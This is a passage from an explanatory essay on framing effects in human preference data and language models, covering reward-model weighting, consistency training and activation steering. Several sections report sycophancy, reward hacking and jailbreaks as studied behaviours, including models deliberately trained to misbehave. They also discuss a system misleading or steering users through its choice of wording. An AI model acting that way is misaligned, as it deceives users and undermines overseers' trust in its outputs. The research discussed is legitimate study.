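| Separate answers for "equally good", "this difference should not count", "both are wrong" and "unsure" | Preferences that exist only because people had to choose |
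| A code that links each person's answers without revealing who they are | Changes within individuals |

Several people should check that the paired frames describe the same facts, and should look for anything readers might infer from the wording. A similarity score can suggest pairs but can't replace this check. Interviewing a few annotators would help find those who consistently read a term such as "harmful" in an unexpected way.

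Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating at least 5% of items, with 20 or more others in between so that people don't answer from memory. For a project with 10,000 judgments at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds 500 judgments and $250 to a budget of $5,000. This is enough to spot very erratic annotators but not to measure a modest framing effect. In the earlier example, 14% of verdicts reversed when the item was repeated in the same frame and 20% when it was repeated in a different one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a developer would need about 610 repeated judgments of each kind, costing about $610 in total. The developer would need more if each annotator supplied many of them, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

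Measuring the effect for a single case takes far more people. If a frame moves opinion from 45% to 55%, a developer needs about 390 people per frame to detect it with the same reliability. Most preference datasets have only a few judgments per case, so developers could use them to estimate an average framing effect across many cases but not to identify which verdicts depend on the frame. To identify those verdicts, developers would have to choose a few important moral cases and ask several hundred people about each.

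## Which methods reduce framing sensitivity, and what has been shown for them?

Developers can try to reduce framing effects when they collect judgments, turn those judgments into a reward, or modify the model after training. There is evidence that methods at each stage can make answers more consistent. It is much harder to show that the consistent answers are better, because most moral questions have no agreed answer to check them against.

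### Balancing the data

The simplest correction is to counterbalance the frames by assigning them to annotators at random. For example, half of the annotators would see Push before Switch, and the other half would see Switch first.

In the disease problem, counterbalancing the two wordings evenly gave a learned gap of −0.12 between the sure option and the gamble, compared with +0.94 for the lives-saved wording alone and −1.27 for the lives-lost wording alone. The result no longer depends on which wording the developer used, but it can still be wrong. If the lives-saved wording drew out what people really think, the counterbalanced result is off by 1.06 and has the wrong sign. If the lives-lost wording did, it is off by 1.15. A developer who used only one wording would have been either exactly right or off by 2.21. So if one of the wordings is accurate, counterbalancing avoids the larger error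 but guarantees one about half that size.

The average also depends on which frames are included. If two wordings described deaths and one described lives saved, and 22% chose the sure option under each deaths wording, the pooled share would be 39% and the learned gap −0.46. There is no rule for how many variants of each frame a balanced dataset should contain.

Recording which frame each person saw makes better averages possible. In the earlier example, Agamemnon valued obeying the goddess at +7 and killing his daughter at −4, and pooling his answers gave a gap of only +0.03. With the frames recorded and enough answers, a developer could estimate the +7 and the −4 separately. Their average is +1.5, which at least shows that he prefers the sacrifice. (Adding them gives the correct +3, but only because each frame in this example shows exactly one of the two things he cares about.)

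A language model acting as judge can compare every pair in both orders without remembering its first answer. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) used this method while training a small model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue about moral dilemmas. The model judged its own arguments in pairs, and when its preference reversed with the order, the researchers counted the pair as a tie.

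They also checked the judge on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated. The small model's choice changed with the order of the arguments on 35.1% of pairs where people had little or no preference, and on 22.7% where they had a strong one, compared with 2.6% for a larger model on the strong-preference pairs. A tie from the small judge therefore often meant that it couldn't tell which argument was better, rather than that the two were equally good. When it chose the same argument in both orders on the close pairs, it agreed with people 55% of the time, barely better than guessing.

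### Giving suspect choices less weight

Removing inconsistent annotators is a blunt way to clean up data, and in PluriHarms it would mostly have left the stricter people. Horter and colleagues keep every annotator but reduce the influence of individual choices that look biased. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model reads the question, the two answers and the annotator's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias.
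2. A formula turns D into a separate rationality parameter for that choice, β = logistic(k(θ − D)), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The threshold θ is the value of D at which β equals one half, and k sets how sharply β falls as D rises.
3. The reward model trains on all the choices, using each one's own β in the logistic choice rule, and the rest of RLHF proceeds as usual.

Suppose k = 10 and θ = 0.5. A choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of logistic(3), or 0.95, and a choice with D = 0.8 gets logistic(−3), or 0.05. At the start of training, when all the rewards are equal, the first choice moves the scores about 20 times as much as the second.

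Giving each person their own β, which measures how reliably they choose the higher-reward answer, lets a minority of sound choices outweigh a biased majority. Suppose three people pick a biased answer and one picks the sound answer. If all four have the same positive β, the best-fitting reward gap is ln(3)/β in favour of the biased answer, so changing β changes the size of the gap but not its direction. If the three who picked the biased answer have a β of 0.05 and the fourth has a β of 0.95, the best fit favours the sound answer by about 2.5.

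The main test used CogBias, a dataset of about 29,000 questions designed to trigger 29 cognitive biases. Horter and colleagues labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four and trained Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, on these labels. After training, the model gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4%. When trained with a fixed β, it learned to choose the biased answer nearly every time, picking the correct one of the two options in only about 1.7% of cases.

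| Share of sound labels | Correct answers, fixed β | Correct answers, adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| One quarter (main test) | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| One sixth | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The results depend heavily on whether the judging model can detect a bias. For the 21 biases it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers was more than 80 percentage points higher than with the fixed-β model. For the four it detected with less than 55% accuracy, the gain was at most one point. The main test also used a much steeper formula than the example above, with k = 30 and θ = 0.40. With these settings, β drops from 0.82 to 0.18 as D rises from 0.35 to 0.45, so the method comes close to either keeping or discarding each choice.

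No annotators took part in this test. The researchers simulated bias by changing the labels, and every question had a designated right answer. On CogBias, this was the option with the least biased score on the dataset's own metric. The researchers also used known answers to choose k and θ, and used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where it tended to point the wrong way. A project collecting moral judgments would have no such answers.

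Framing raises a further difficulty because the method works only if the judge can identify which answer is biased. In an experiment on a smaller dataset, Horter and colleagues let β depend only on how likely the question was to cause bias. The model's answers were correct 9.4% of the time, no better than with a fixed β. They were correct 54.6% of the time when β depended only on the chosen answer. This difference makes sense, because giving less weight to everyone who answered a question doesn't change which answer is most common. But a frame is part of the question. In the disease problem, the judge may well detect the loaded wording, but it would still have to determine whether the sure option or the gamble is the biased choice.

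That decision could matter more than the wording did. With an even mix of both wordings, and again with k = 10 and θ = 0.5, suppose the judge assigns D = 0.8 to everyone who chose the gamble and 0.2 to everyone who chose the sure option. The learned gap is then +3.6 in favour of the sure option. Swapping the two values of D changes the gap to −3.9. The two wordings on their own produced gaps of only +0.94 and −1.27.

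### Modelling how people go wrong

An older approach is to model people's errors explicitly and use that model to infer their values from their choices. A researcher can either assume a known bias, such as the extra weight people give to losses, or try to learn the bias from behaviour, which Shah and colleagues examined in 2019. According to the summary by Horter and colleagues, Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that modelling structured irrationality can improve the inferred reward.

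Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot separate biases from values, so researchers need other information to learn a bias. One possible source is tasks in which the goal is already known. For example, in the driving game that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used, everyone knew how many points each move was worth, so a bad move revealed an error. The pattern of errors might then carry over to tasks where the goal is unknown. Moral dilemmas have no such known goal unless researchers declare some verdicts correct.

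A wrong model of human error can do more harm than no model. Hong and colleagues studied this problem in 2022, and Horter and colleagues cite them for the point that accurate models of human decisions are critical. For example, published estimates of the valence framing effect include an uncorrected 0.50 standard deviations and a lower figure of 0.22. If the lower estimate is right, a developer who subtracts 0.50 from every judgment leaves an error of 0.28 in the opposite direction, which is larger than the original effect. Subtracting an estimate helps only if it has the right sign and is less than twice the real effect. Since the effect varies a lot between settings, applying the same correction everywhere would make some judgments worse, even if it matched the average effect exactly.

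Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats bias as a problem for every method of human oversight. It proposes either avoiding situations where people are extremely biased or correcting for the bias by "inverting" a model of human behaviour, though it calls learning such a model ambitious. The company's main plan is to work on debate, in which AI systems argue for competing answers in front of a judge. Debate could help by showing one person the considerations behind both frames. But according to the paper, human raters are also likely to give extra weight to what comes first or last (primacy and recency effects), so the order of arguments in a debate would need counterbalancing too.

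Unlike these earlier projects, the 2026 method from Horter and colleagues does not require a formula for each bias. A language model only has to recognise biased choices, which makes it practical to cover dozens of biases at once, but someone still has to know which answers are biased.

### Training a model to answer consistently

Developers can also leave the human data unchanged and train the model to respond in the same way to related prompts. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) describes a general method for this, which adds a term λφ to the ordinary training objective. The function φ scores how well the answers to related prompts agree, and λ sets the weight given to that score. The ordinary objective is still needed because a model that gave the same useless reply to every prompt would be perfectly consistent.

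The two best-known versions of consistency training both start from a clean prompt and a version with a misleading cue, such as the user's own wrong guess at the answer. Bias-augmented consistency training trains the model to give the same answer to the misleading prompt as it gave to the clean one. Activation consistency training trains the model's internal states on the two prompts to match. Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared the two methods on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules). According to *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), both methods reduced sycophancy by similar amounts, and bias-augmented consistency training was more effective against jailbreaks.

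Valence framing is harder to treat in this way because it often has no clean prompt. For sycophancy, a developer can create one by deleting the user's guess. In the disease problem, a developer who treated the lives-saved wording as clean would train the model to recommend the sure option under both wordings, while one who treated the lives-lost wording as clean would train it to recommend the gamble. Both models would pass a test for invariance. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) describes an earlier method that avoids choosing a reference by pairing two prompt formats with the same meaning and using the answers to each to train the model on the other. In the disease problem, this would presumably produce a compromise between the answers to the two wordings, with the same weakness as any other average.

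Fine-tuning seems to help with ordinary paraphrases, where consistent answers are plainly desirable. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which fine-tuning reduced the variation between answers to reworded prompts. Its own method uses reinforcement learning to make consistency the main goal of training.

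Consistency training can also reinforce bad behavior a model already has. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained open models to misbehave in specific ways, then applied seven consistency methods across 602 runs. Bias-augmented training cut reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) by an average of 48.5 percentage points. But it increased sycophancy by 10 points, and activation consistency training increased it by 18.8. Across all seven methods, only a quarter of the runs on sycophantic models reduced sycophancy.

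Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking is fragile and takes many forms, whereas agreeing with the user is a stable habit that persists when the prompt changes. Their sycophantic models also often gave sycophantic answers to the clean prompts, so training reproduced the sycophancy. Irpan and colleagues, by contrast, started with ordinary models whose clean answers were usually fine. The increase nearly disappeared in models that had already been instruction-tuned, where the average change was −0.2 points, compared with +19.8 in base models. Agreement did not account for all of the benefit, since training models on individual answers they had generated reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs.

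The two biases that Cheung and colleagues found in moral advice would probably respond differently to this training. Training on both versions of a question could reduce the bias towards answering "no", because that bias makes the advice depend on the wording. It would leave omission bias unchanged or strengthen it, because omission bias favours the same option in both versions, so a consistency test would not reveal it.

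Training on moral arguments can also improve one kind of consistency without improving moral judgment. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained their small model on 156 dilemmas from classic novels, rewarding the arguments it judged best. On a separate set of ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the order of the options changed 14.3% of the model's verdicts before training and 6.6% after.

Other measures stayed flat or got worse. After training, the model accepted the assumptions built into users' accounts of their problems in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%. It took the narrator's side about as often as before, and its accuracy at choosing the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. When it judged arguments, order affected it more than before training, with reversals on 38.5% of pairs, up from about 30%.

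Adding examples to the prompt also made the original model more consistent, without any training. Four carefully chosen examples reduced its order reversals to 2.1%, and even arbitrary examples reduced them to 4.3%. With the chosen examples, however, the model accepted the user's assumptions in 29% of cases. A developer who tested only the order of the options would have missed this and thought this version was the best.

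### Changing the model while it answers

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce framing effects in language models without retraining them. They first built FRAGILE, a benchmark of 24,070 scenarios about moral dilemmas, medical triage, legal cases and conflicts between social roles. Other language models rewrote the scenarios or their options in three ways. *Value-tinted* retellings emphasise a particular value, such as security or independence. *Temporal* frames stress an option's short-term or long-term consequences. *Vivid* frames describe an option as an immediate, concrete action.

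The paper's detailed results list flip rates of 28.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, 21.9% for Mistral 7B and 32.3% for Qwen2.5 7B. These average 27.6%, not the 28.6% that the paper reports as its average. The models are small and old by late-2026 standards, and the benchmark was designed to push them away from their original choices. In the temporal frames, for example, it used short-term wording for the option a model had rejected and long-term wording for the one it had chosen. The flip rates therefore measure how often wording designed to change a model's choice does so, not how often a random rewording would.

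Rewording that keeps the same emphasis also changes many verdicts. The table compares the three models' average flip rates for the frames and for plain paraphrases.

| Type of frame | Flip rate with the frame | Flip rate with a plain paraphrase | Flip rate with the frame, using VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted | 41.1% | 20.3% | 25.6% |
| Temporal | 30.4% | 19.7% | 16.5% |
| Vivid | 13.3% | 14.6% | 10.4% |

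About half of the judgments that flipped when a case was retold in value-laden language might have flipped with any rewording, and vivid language had no more effect than a paraphrase. The 28.6% figure is therefore a poor measure of the effect of framing alone.

#### Does prompting fail?

Telling the models to evaluate the options objectively seemed to make them more sensitive to framing, as overall flip rates rose to between 50.7% and 53.1%. Asking for a rationale before the decision did not help either. But two random answers to a two-option question would differ about 50% of the time, and Hwang and colleagues note that these prompts often changed the models' baseline answers. The instructions may have made the models erratic, or shifted all their answers, without making them more sensitive to the frames.

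A different prompt, a general instruction to rely on core values, worked better. When the researchers put it in the system prompt, the flip rate fell from 28.6% to 20.8% for Llama and from 32.3% to 22.0% for Qwen, but barely changed for Mistral. Placing the instruction before or after the scenario instead helped only Qwen. The evidence therefore shows that some prompts fail and that their position matters, not that prompting fails in general.

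#### Steering and projection

Hwang and colleagues propose VALIGN, a method that combines such an instruction with two changes to the model's internal state. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point. VALIGN changes that point at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

- **Steering.** The researchers ask the model what values it uses to make decisions and record its internal state as a direction, w. While the model reads a scenario, they add a multiple of w to its state, changing h to h + αw.
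- **Projection.** They compare the model's states with and without temporal and vivid frames, and find the four directions in which those frames move the state most. They then remove whatever part of the steered state lies along those directions.

In a two-dimensional example, a scenario puts the model's state at (3, 4) and an urgent wording moves it to (5, 4), so the frame changes only the first coordinate. Projection sets that coordinate to zero. Both versions then end up at (0, 4), and the wording can no longer affect the decision through this layer's state.

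With the full method, the overall flip rate fell to 13.2% for Llama, 18.2% for Mistral and 21.1% for Qwen. Qwen's rate is less than one point below its rate with the system prompt alone. The internal changes mattered more for Llama, where they accounted for about half of the improvement. Removing projection from the Llama version raised its flip rate on temporal frames from 13.3% to 45.6%, compared with 30.2% for the unmodified model. Removing steering had almost no effect on those frames but raised the flip rate on value-tinted retellings from 12.8% to 28.7%.

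Projection may remove useful information along with the frame. If the same direction represents both urgent wording and real urgency, a model that ignores it could also miss a patient who needs immediate treatment. Accuracy on the triage questions did not fall, but after the intervention it was between 46% and 54%, about what guessing between two patients would give. On the role conflicts, VALIGN raised Qwen's accuracy by 16.5 percentage points with temporal frames but lowered Llama's by 14.3 points with the same frames. It also lowered Mistral's accuracy on value-tinted retellings by 18.8 points, to 42.1%.

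### Is a value-tinted retelling still the same case?

All of these figures count a changed verdict as a failure, which is fair only if the retelling describes the same case. Retellings that emphasise a particular value changed the most verdicts, and they are also the least likely to describe the same case. In an example from Hwang and colleagues, someone could sacrifice a child to prevent a disaster that "might extinguish human civilization". The retelling, which emphasises security, calls the disaster "certain and absolute". It also says the sacrifice is the only way to prevent the disaster, which the original does not.

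Both changes matter morally. Many people who would refuse to sacrifice a child to prevent a possible disaster might accept it if the disaster were certain and there were no alternative. This example still got full marks in the benchmark's quality check. A language model did most of the checking, and a retelling could pass with one or two minor details added or removed. In another example, "harmful ideology" in a post becomes "a contested idea", which leaves out the claim that it is harmful. Some of the 41.1% must therefore be reasonable responses to different facts, though nobody knows how much.

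Other retellings may keep every fact but draw attention to a neglected moral reason, as the two descriptions of Agamemnon's act do. Training a model to ignore such retellings could make it worse at recognising moral reasons that the first description did not emphasise. VALIGN carries a form of this risk because it steers the model towards the values the model reports having, which may not be the ones that matter most in the case.

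A better test would measure both how often a model changes its verdict when only the presentation changes and how often it does so when a morally important fact changes. A model that always chose the first option in a fixed list would score perfectly on the first measure and fail the second. When retellings of a story each emphasize a different value, researchers could also write a fuller version that includes the considerations from every retelling, and have people check that it adds no facts. If the model's verdict on the fuller version stays the same whichever consideration comes first, that verdict is a better target for correcting its other answers than its answer to the original wording, which is also just one frame.

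## Should a learner keep, remove or disclose framing sensitivity?

Whether a developer should correct a framing effect depends partly on what the system is for. A system that predicts people's judgments should reproduce their framing effects. For example, if another class of students were given the disease problem, a good forecast would be that 72% will choose the sure option if the wording describes lives saved and 22% if it describes deaths. A model that ignores the wording might forecast 47% for both and be wrong by 25 percentage points each time.

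If a model that reproduces human framing effects advises a health minister on which programme to choose, it will recommend whichever one the minister's wording favours. The minister may take the recommendation as independent support.

RLHF trains a reward model to predict annotators' judgments, then uses it to train the chatbot. If the reward model accurately predicts a framing effect in those judgments, training carries the effect into the chatbot's advice. So it makes sense to keep the effect in the data, along with a record of the frame, and to decide separately whether the system, when it advises or acts, should keep the effect, remove it, or tell the user about it.

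### The case for keeping it

Annotators gave the answers in the data, and a developer who changes those answers may be replacing the public's judgment with their own. Coyne warns of elitism and paternalism when a few designers decide how a system should behave.

Some biases may also be useful. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, point out that many biases come from heuristics, mental shortcuts that work well enough in many situations. They also argue that a model without biases would not be neutral. In their example, a self-driving car is heading towards three pedestrians and could turn and hit one instead. A car biased towards inaction will keep going. Correcting the bias means deciding that the car should turn, which is also a moral position.

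Dentella and colleagues consider keeping only the biases that perform well in practice. But somebody would have to decide what counts as performing well, and the answer varies between situations and groups of people. Their argument shows that a lower bias score alone doesn't establish that a model has improved, but they ran no experiment to test whether models with more biases make better decisions.

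The weakness of this case is that people gave different answers in different frames. A developer who keeps the answers to one wording, usually one the developer chose, respects only half of what people would have said. Leaving the data unchanged therefore still involves the developer's judgment.

Useful heuristics also don't always produce framing effects. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) built models that copy the rules people use to decide which of two patients should receive a kidney. Some people consider whether a patient has any dependents, but not how many. Others count the features that favour each patient. The models predicted people's choices at least as accurately as earlier ones. Part of their motivation for building the models was trust, since a participant in a related study had worried that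 AI systems "don't think like a human".

Yet Cousins and colleagues also required that the order of the patients make no difference. If a model chooses patient A 70% of the time when A comes first, it must also choose A 70% of the time when A comes second. They describe such requirements as partly prescriptive. They kept people's shortcuts but ruled out order effects, so a developer can accept the argument for heuristics without keeping every framing effect. They still had to choose what to keep, and Dentella and colleagues said somebody would have to make that choice.

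### The case for removing it

Two sisters might ask the same chatbot whether their father should have an operation. One writes that 90% of patients survive it and the other that 10% die. If the chatbot recommends the operation to one sister and advises the other against it, the family is worse off than if neither had asked. Framing sensitivity also lets whoever writes the description influence the judgment. A company could test different versions of its account on an automated complaints system until one gets a favourable ruling.

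Van Nuenen and Sachdeva raise a related concern that outcomes may unfairly depend on how well people present their case. When they rewrote stories from the Reddit forum, 58% of the verdicts that flipped changed whether the narrator was to blame at all. The models also explained their verdicts more confidently when the story was in the third person. A person who knows how to write a detached, formal account could therefore get both a different verdict and one that sounds more authoritative. This unfairness is plausible, but the study didn't test for it by comparing users with different levels of education or writing skill.

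The main objection to removing the effect is that consistent advice can be wrong for everyone. Suppose one of the two disease programmes really is better, and half of a chatbot's users describe the problem in each wording. A chatbot that follows the wording gives bad advice to half of them. One that always recommends the same programme gives bad advice to everyone or to no one. If the developer picked that programme by tossing a coin, the expected share of bad advice is still 50%. If the developer has a 70% chance of picking the better programme, the expected share falls to 30%. Removing the effect is fairer because all users get the same advice, but it improves advice on average only if the developer knows something about which programme is better.

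Removing framing sensitivity also does harm when the user's wording carries information. A user who calls a plan "reckless" may know something about it that isn't in the rest of the message.

### The case for disclosing it

A chatbot could also check its own answer by rewording the user's case without changing the facts, answering each version and comparing the results. If the verdict stays the same, the chatbot gives it. If it changes, the chatbot tells the user so, shows both descriptions and leaves the decision to them. The sisters would both read that 90 of 100 patients survive and 10 die, and that the chatbot's recommendation depends on which number comes first.

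Some people say they want this kind of restraint. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), AI that pushes a position was among the things respondents disliked most, with 18% opposed, and some wanted AI to "leave the decision to the human".

#### Does seeing both frames help people decide?

The best evidence comes from choices about money. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, gave 596 students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, some of which were equivalent but looked different. When a student's answers conflicted, the researchers showed both on one screen and asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two cases. Students could change either answer, both or neither.

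Among the 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of possible cases. Students may have guessed that the researchers wanted consistent answers, so the researchers also asked them to reconsider pairs that were already consistent. Students revised 46.0% of the inconsistent choices but only 1.9% of the consistent ones, so they weren't simply changing answers whenever asked. The researchers found no systematic shift towards caution or risk, although their estimates were noisy.

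However, the students did not accept every principle, and they kept violating one that told them to ignore outcomes that might have happened but didn't. Benjamin and colleagues relate this to reference points, which prospect theory also uses to explain the disease problem. The experiment is therefore less reassuring about valence framing than its averages suggest.

Results from other experiments differ on how often people regard such inconsistencies as mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which principles they wanted their choices to satisfy, then let them revise lottery choices that conflicted with those principles. Many people endorsed the standard principles and revised their choices to fit. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed this design because critics thought it made the principles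 too attractive. For instance, the original study presented them alongside implausible ones and offered revisions only to people who endorsed a principle and then broke it.

In the new version, about 70% of the violations that the researchers could clearly classify were deliberate, and 30% were mistakes. One of the principles, which resembles invariance, requires people to treat two lotteries alike if they offer the same chances of the same prizes. People also violated this principle more often on purpose than by mistake.

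Herweg and colleagues chose lotteries that gave people a reason to break the rules. Two lotteries can offer the same chances of the same prizes but pay out on different numbers, so one of them may be more likely to leave a person with nothing when the rejected option would have paid €30. Someone who wants to avoid regretting their choice has a reason to treat the two lotteries differently. Rewording the disease problem creates no such difference. The experiments may therefore conflict less than they seem to, and it is reasonable to expect people to drop a framing effect when they see no reason for it and keep it when they do. However, the participants in these studies did not judge moral cases.

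#### Limits of disclosure

Showing a user both descriptions could still influence them through the order. A chatbot can vary the order, but one description has to come first. Disclosure also requires someone who can make the decision. A system that moderates thousands of posts an hour has to decide what to do with each one itself, and a user who asked for advice because they couldn't decide may not find it helpful to hear that the chatbot is also undecided.

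Rewording the question also won't reveal a framing effect that came from the annotation instrument. Only the developer can disclose such an effect, by publishing how annotators' judgments varied with the instrument. D'Alonzo and colleagues find that developers currently disclose too little about RLHF for outsiders to judge whose values a system reflects.

### What are the annotators for?

Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators can have, and developers often don't say which one they intend.

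- **Extension.** Annotators apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. OpenAI took this approach with InstructGPT, an early model trained by RLHF. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favoured annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time.
- **Evidence.** Annotators help the designers find something out, either a fact, such as whether an answer is true, or what a community believes.
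- **Authority.** Annotators have some right to decide how the system behaves because they represent the public. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". A lone annotator has no such right. The group has to be random or representative, and the company has to agree to be bound by it.

The right response to a framing effect is different for each role. In PluriHarms, one person's harm rating fell from 100 to 0 between two similar requests about a nuclear reactor, but those requests may differ in more than wording. In a simpler, invented case, a parent asks a chatbot how to read a 15-year-old's messages without the child knowing. The parent wants to "keep an eye on" the messages in one version and "spy on" them in the other. On a scale from 0 to 100, annotators give the first version an average harm rating of 40 and the second 65. If the chatbot refuses requests rated above 50, it will answer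 the first version and refuse the second.

#### If annotators extend the designers' judgment

The designers can overrule the annotators. If the designers' policy is that parents may monitor children under 16, the rating of 65 is wrong by that standard, and they can lower it. They owe the annotators no explanation, because the annotators' ratings were only a substitute for the designers' own.

But designers are susceptible to framing too, and expertise in philosophy did not protect people from it. A designer who has read only the "spy on" version may write a stricter policy than one who has read only the other. Designers should therefore compare both versions before they set the policy.

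#### If annotators provide evidence

If the designers want to know whether the monitoring would harm the child, they can treat the two ratings as inaccurate measurements and try to estimate the error. They could do this with other requests whose effects on children researchers have already measured. If harsh words raised the ratings of those requests by 20 points and mild words lowered them by 5, the corrected rating is 45 in both versions (65 − 20 and 40 + 5), and the chatbot should help both parents.

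This correction requires cases with known answers. Without them, the designers would have no more reason to believe 45 than 40 or 65.

If the designers instead want to know what the community thinks of such requests, the gap between 40 and 65 may be part of the answer, since people may really disapprove more of what they call spying. The designers should then record the ratings for each version and how widely they vary. Coyne recommends keeping the spread of opinion when annotators report community standards, because a majority label doesn't show it.

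#### If annotators have authority

Now suppose the annotators are a representative panel, and the question is whether the chatbot *should* answer. The designers can't lower the panel's rating to fit their policy or subtract 20 points from it, because the panel never agreed to either. But they could ask the panel again, showing everyone both versions in random order, explaining that the parent would do the same thing in each, and letting members answer the two differently if they see a reason to.

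Even then, the result depends on the voting rule. Suppose 90 of the 200 members want the chatbot to answer both versions and 80 want it to refuse both. The other 30 want it to answer only the mild version, because they think "spy on" suggests a hostile parent. If the panel votes on each version separately, 120 members want the chatbot to answer the mild one and 110 want it to refuse the harsh one. The chatbot would then answer one and refuse the other, although 170 of the 200 members think it should treat the parents alike.

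The panel could avoid this by first voting on whether the wording should matter and then choosing one answer for both versions. The 30 members who lost the first vote would decide the second. Either rule could be fair, but the panel should agree on one before anyone knows which result it will produce.

Using the panel's second answer also needs a justification. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier or later moral preference when the two differ. Here there is more reason to follow the later answer, because members gave it after seeing both wordings. Some would have changed their answers anyway, so a comparison group should reconsider the request without seeing the other wording.

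#### Choosing a role

In Coyne's view, the choice depends mainly on whether anything independent of the annotators settles the question. Annotators should provide evidence about the facts when the question is the correct dose of a medicine, and about the community's standards when it is whether a song lyric is offensive. But where reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard settles the matter, treating annotators as evidence is a mistake, and the developer has to choose between extension and authority.

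The disease problem seems to be one of these contested questions. If so, developers shouldn't treat its framing effect as a measurement error and calculate a corrected answer. They can either take responsibility for a policy of their own (extension) or ask a representative group to decide (authority). Coyne thinks extension keeps the company clearly accountable for harm, while authority is more legitimate for decisions that greatly affect the public.

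Developers can also mislead people about which role they used. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company presents a system's behaviour as the judgment of experts or the public while keeping much of the control. A company would be doing this if it altered framed answers by its own standard and then advertised a model that reflects the public's values. The alteration might still be sensible, but the company should present it as its own decision.

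### Who decides that an answer is a mistake?

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which gives less weight to choices that look biased, risks paternalism because a language model overrules what people explicitly said. They say they apply it only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that people use shortcuts because their time and attention are limited, and a language model doesn't have the same limits.

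This reply works well for the bank teller question. Probability theory proves that a woman can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, and anyone can check the proof. Correcting people's answers produces the ones they were trying to give.

Psychologists can study a bias in moral judgment thoroughly without knowing which answers are wrong. Framing is one of the most thoroughly studied effects in psychology, and the experiments show that judgments shift, but not whether a government should choose a gamble over a certain outcome. Psychologists have also studied omission bias for decades, and philosophers still disagree about whether it is an error. Giving a model more time to think doesn't settle these questions either, because it still has to decide how much weight certainty deserves when lives are at stake.

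The language model used to detect bias may have moral leanings. In the study by Cheung and colleagues, models preferred inaction more strongly than the public did. A model with that preference might flag a person's choice to act as biased, and correcting it would move the data further from what people think. Nobody has tested whether this happens, but a developer could check by giving the model pairs of cases that swap which option requires acting.

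Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, defend correction on different grounds. They argue that people's choices often reproduce failures they say they want to escape. For example, users say they want accurate answers but reward answers that agree with them. They conclude that an AI system should meet fixed standards of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness even when people's feedback favours something else.

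This avoids some of the paternalism, because it holds people to aims they have stated themselves. But it helps little with the disease problem, where people have stated no aim that favours one programme. Kazeev and Phan leave contested trade-offs between values open, as long as the answers respect the fixed standards. Their argument supports correcting users who think the two wordings describe different pairs of programmes, and then letting them choose.

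Kazeev and Phan also warn that a system that aims for good outcomes may learn that misleading people can be good for them, since exaggerated confidence in a treatment makes patients more likely to stick to it. They call this the "paternalism loophole" and would close it by making honesty a limit that no benefit can outweigh. Within that limit, they would let a system choose its framing and emphasis as an honest doctor does.

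A system that can choose its wording could use framing to steer people. "Ninety per cent of patients survive" is true, but a system could say it because it predicts that this wording will make patients more likely to accept surgery. Making the system's own verdict invariant to framing wouldn't prevent this, because the system could still pick whichever wording best persuades each user. Developers who want patients to make up their own minds would have to restrict how the system presents options, for example by requiring it to give the survival and death rates together.
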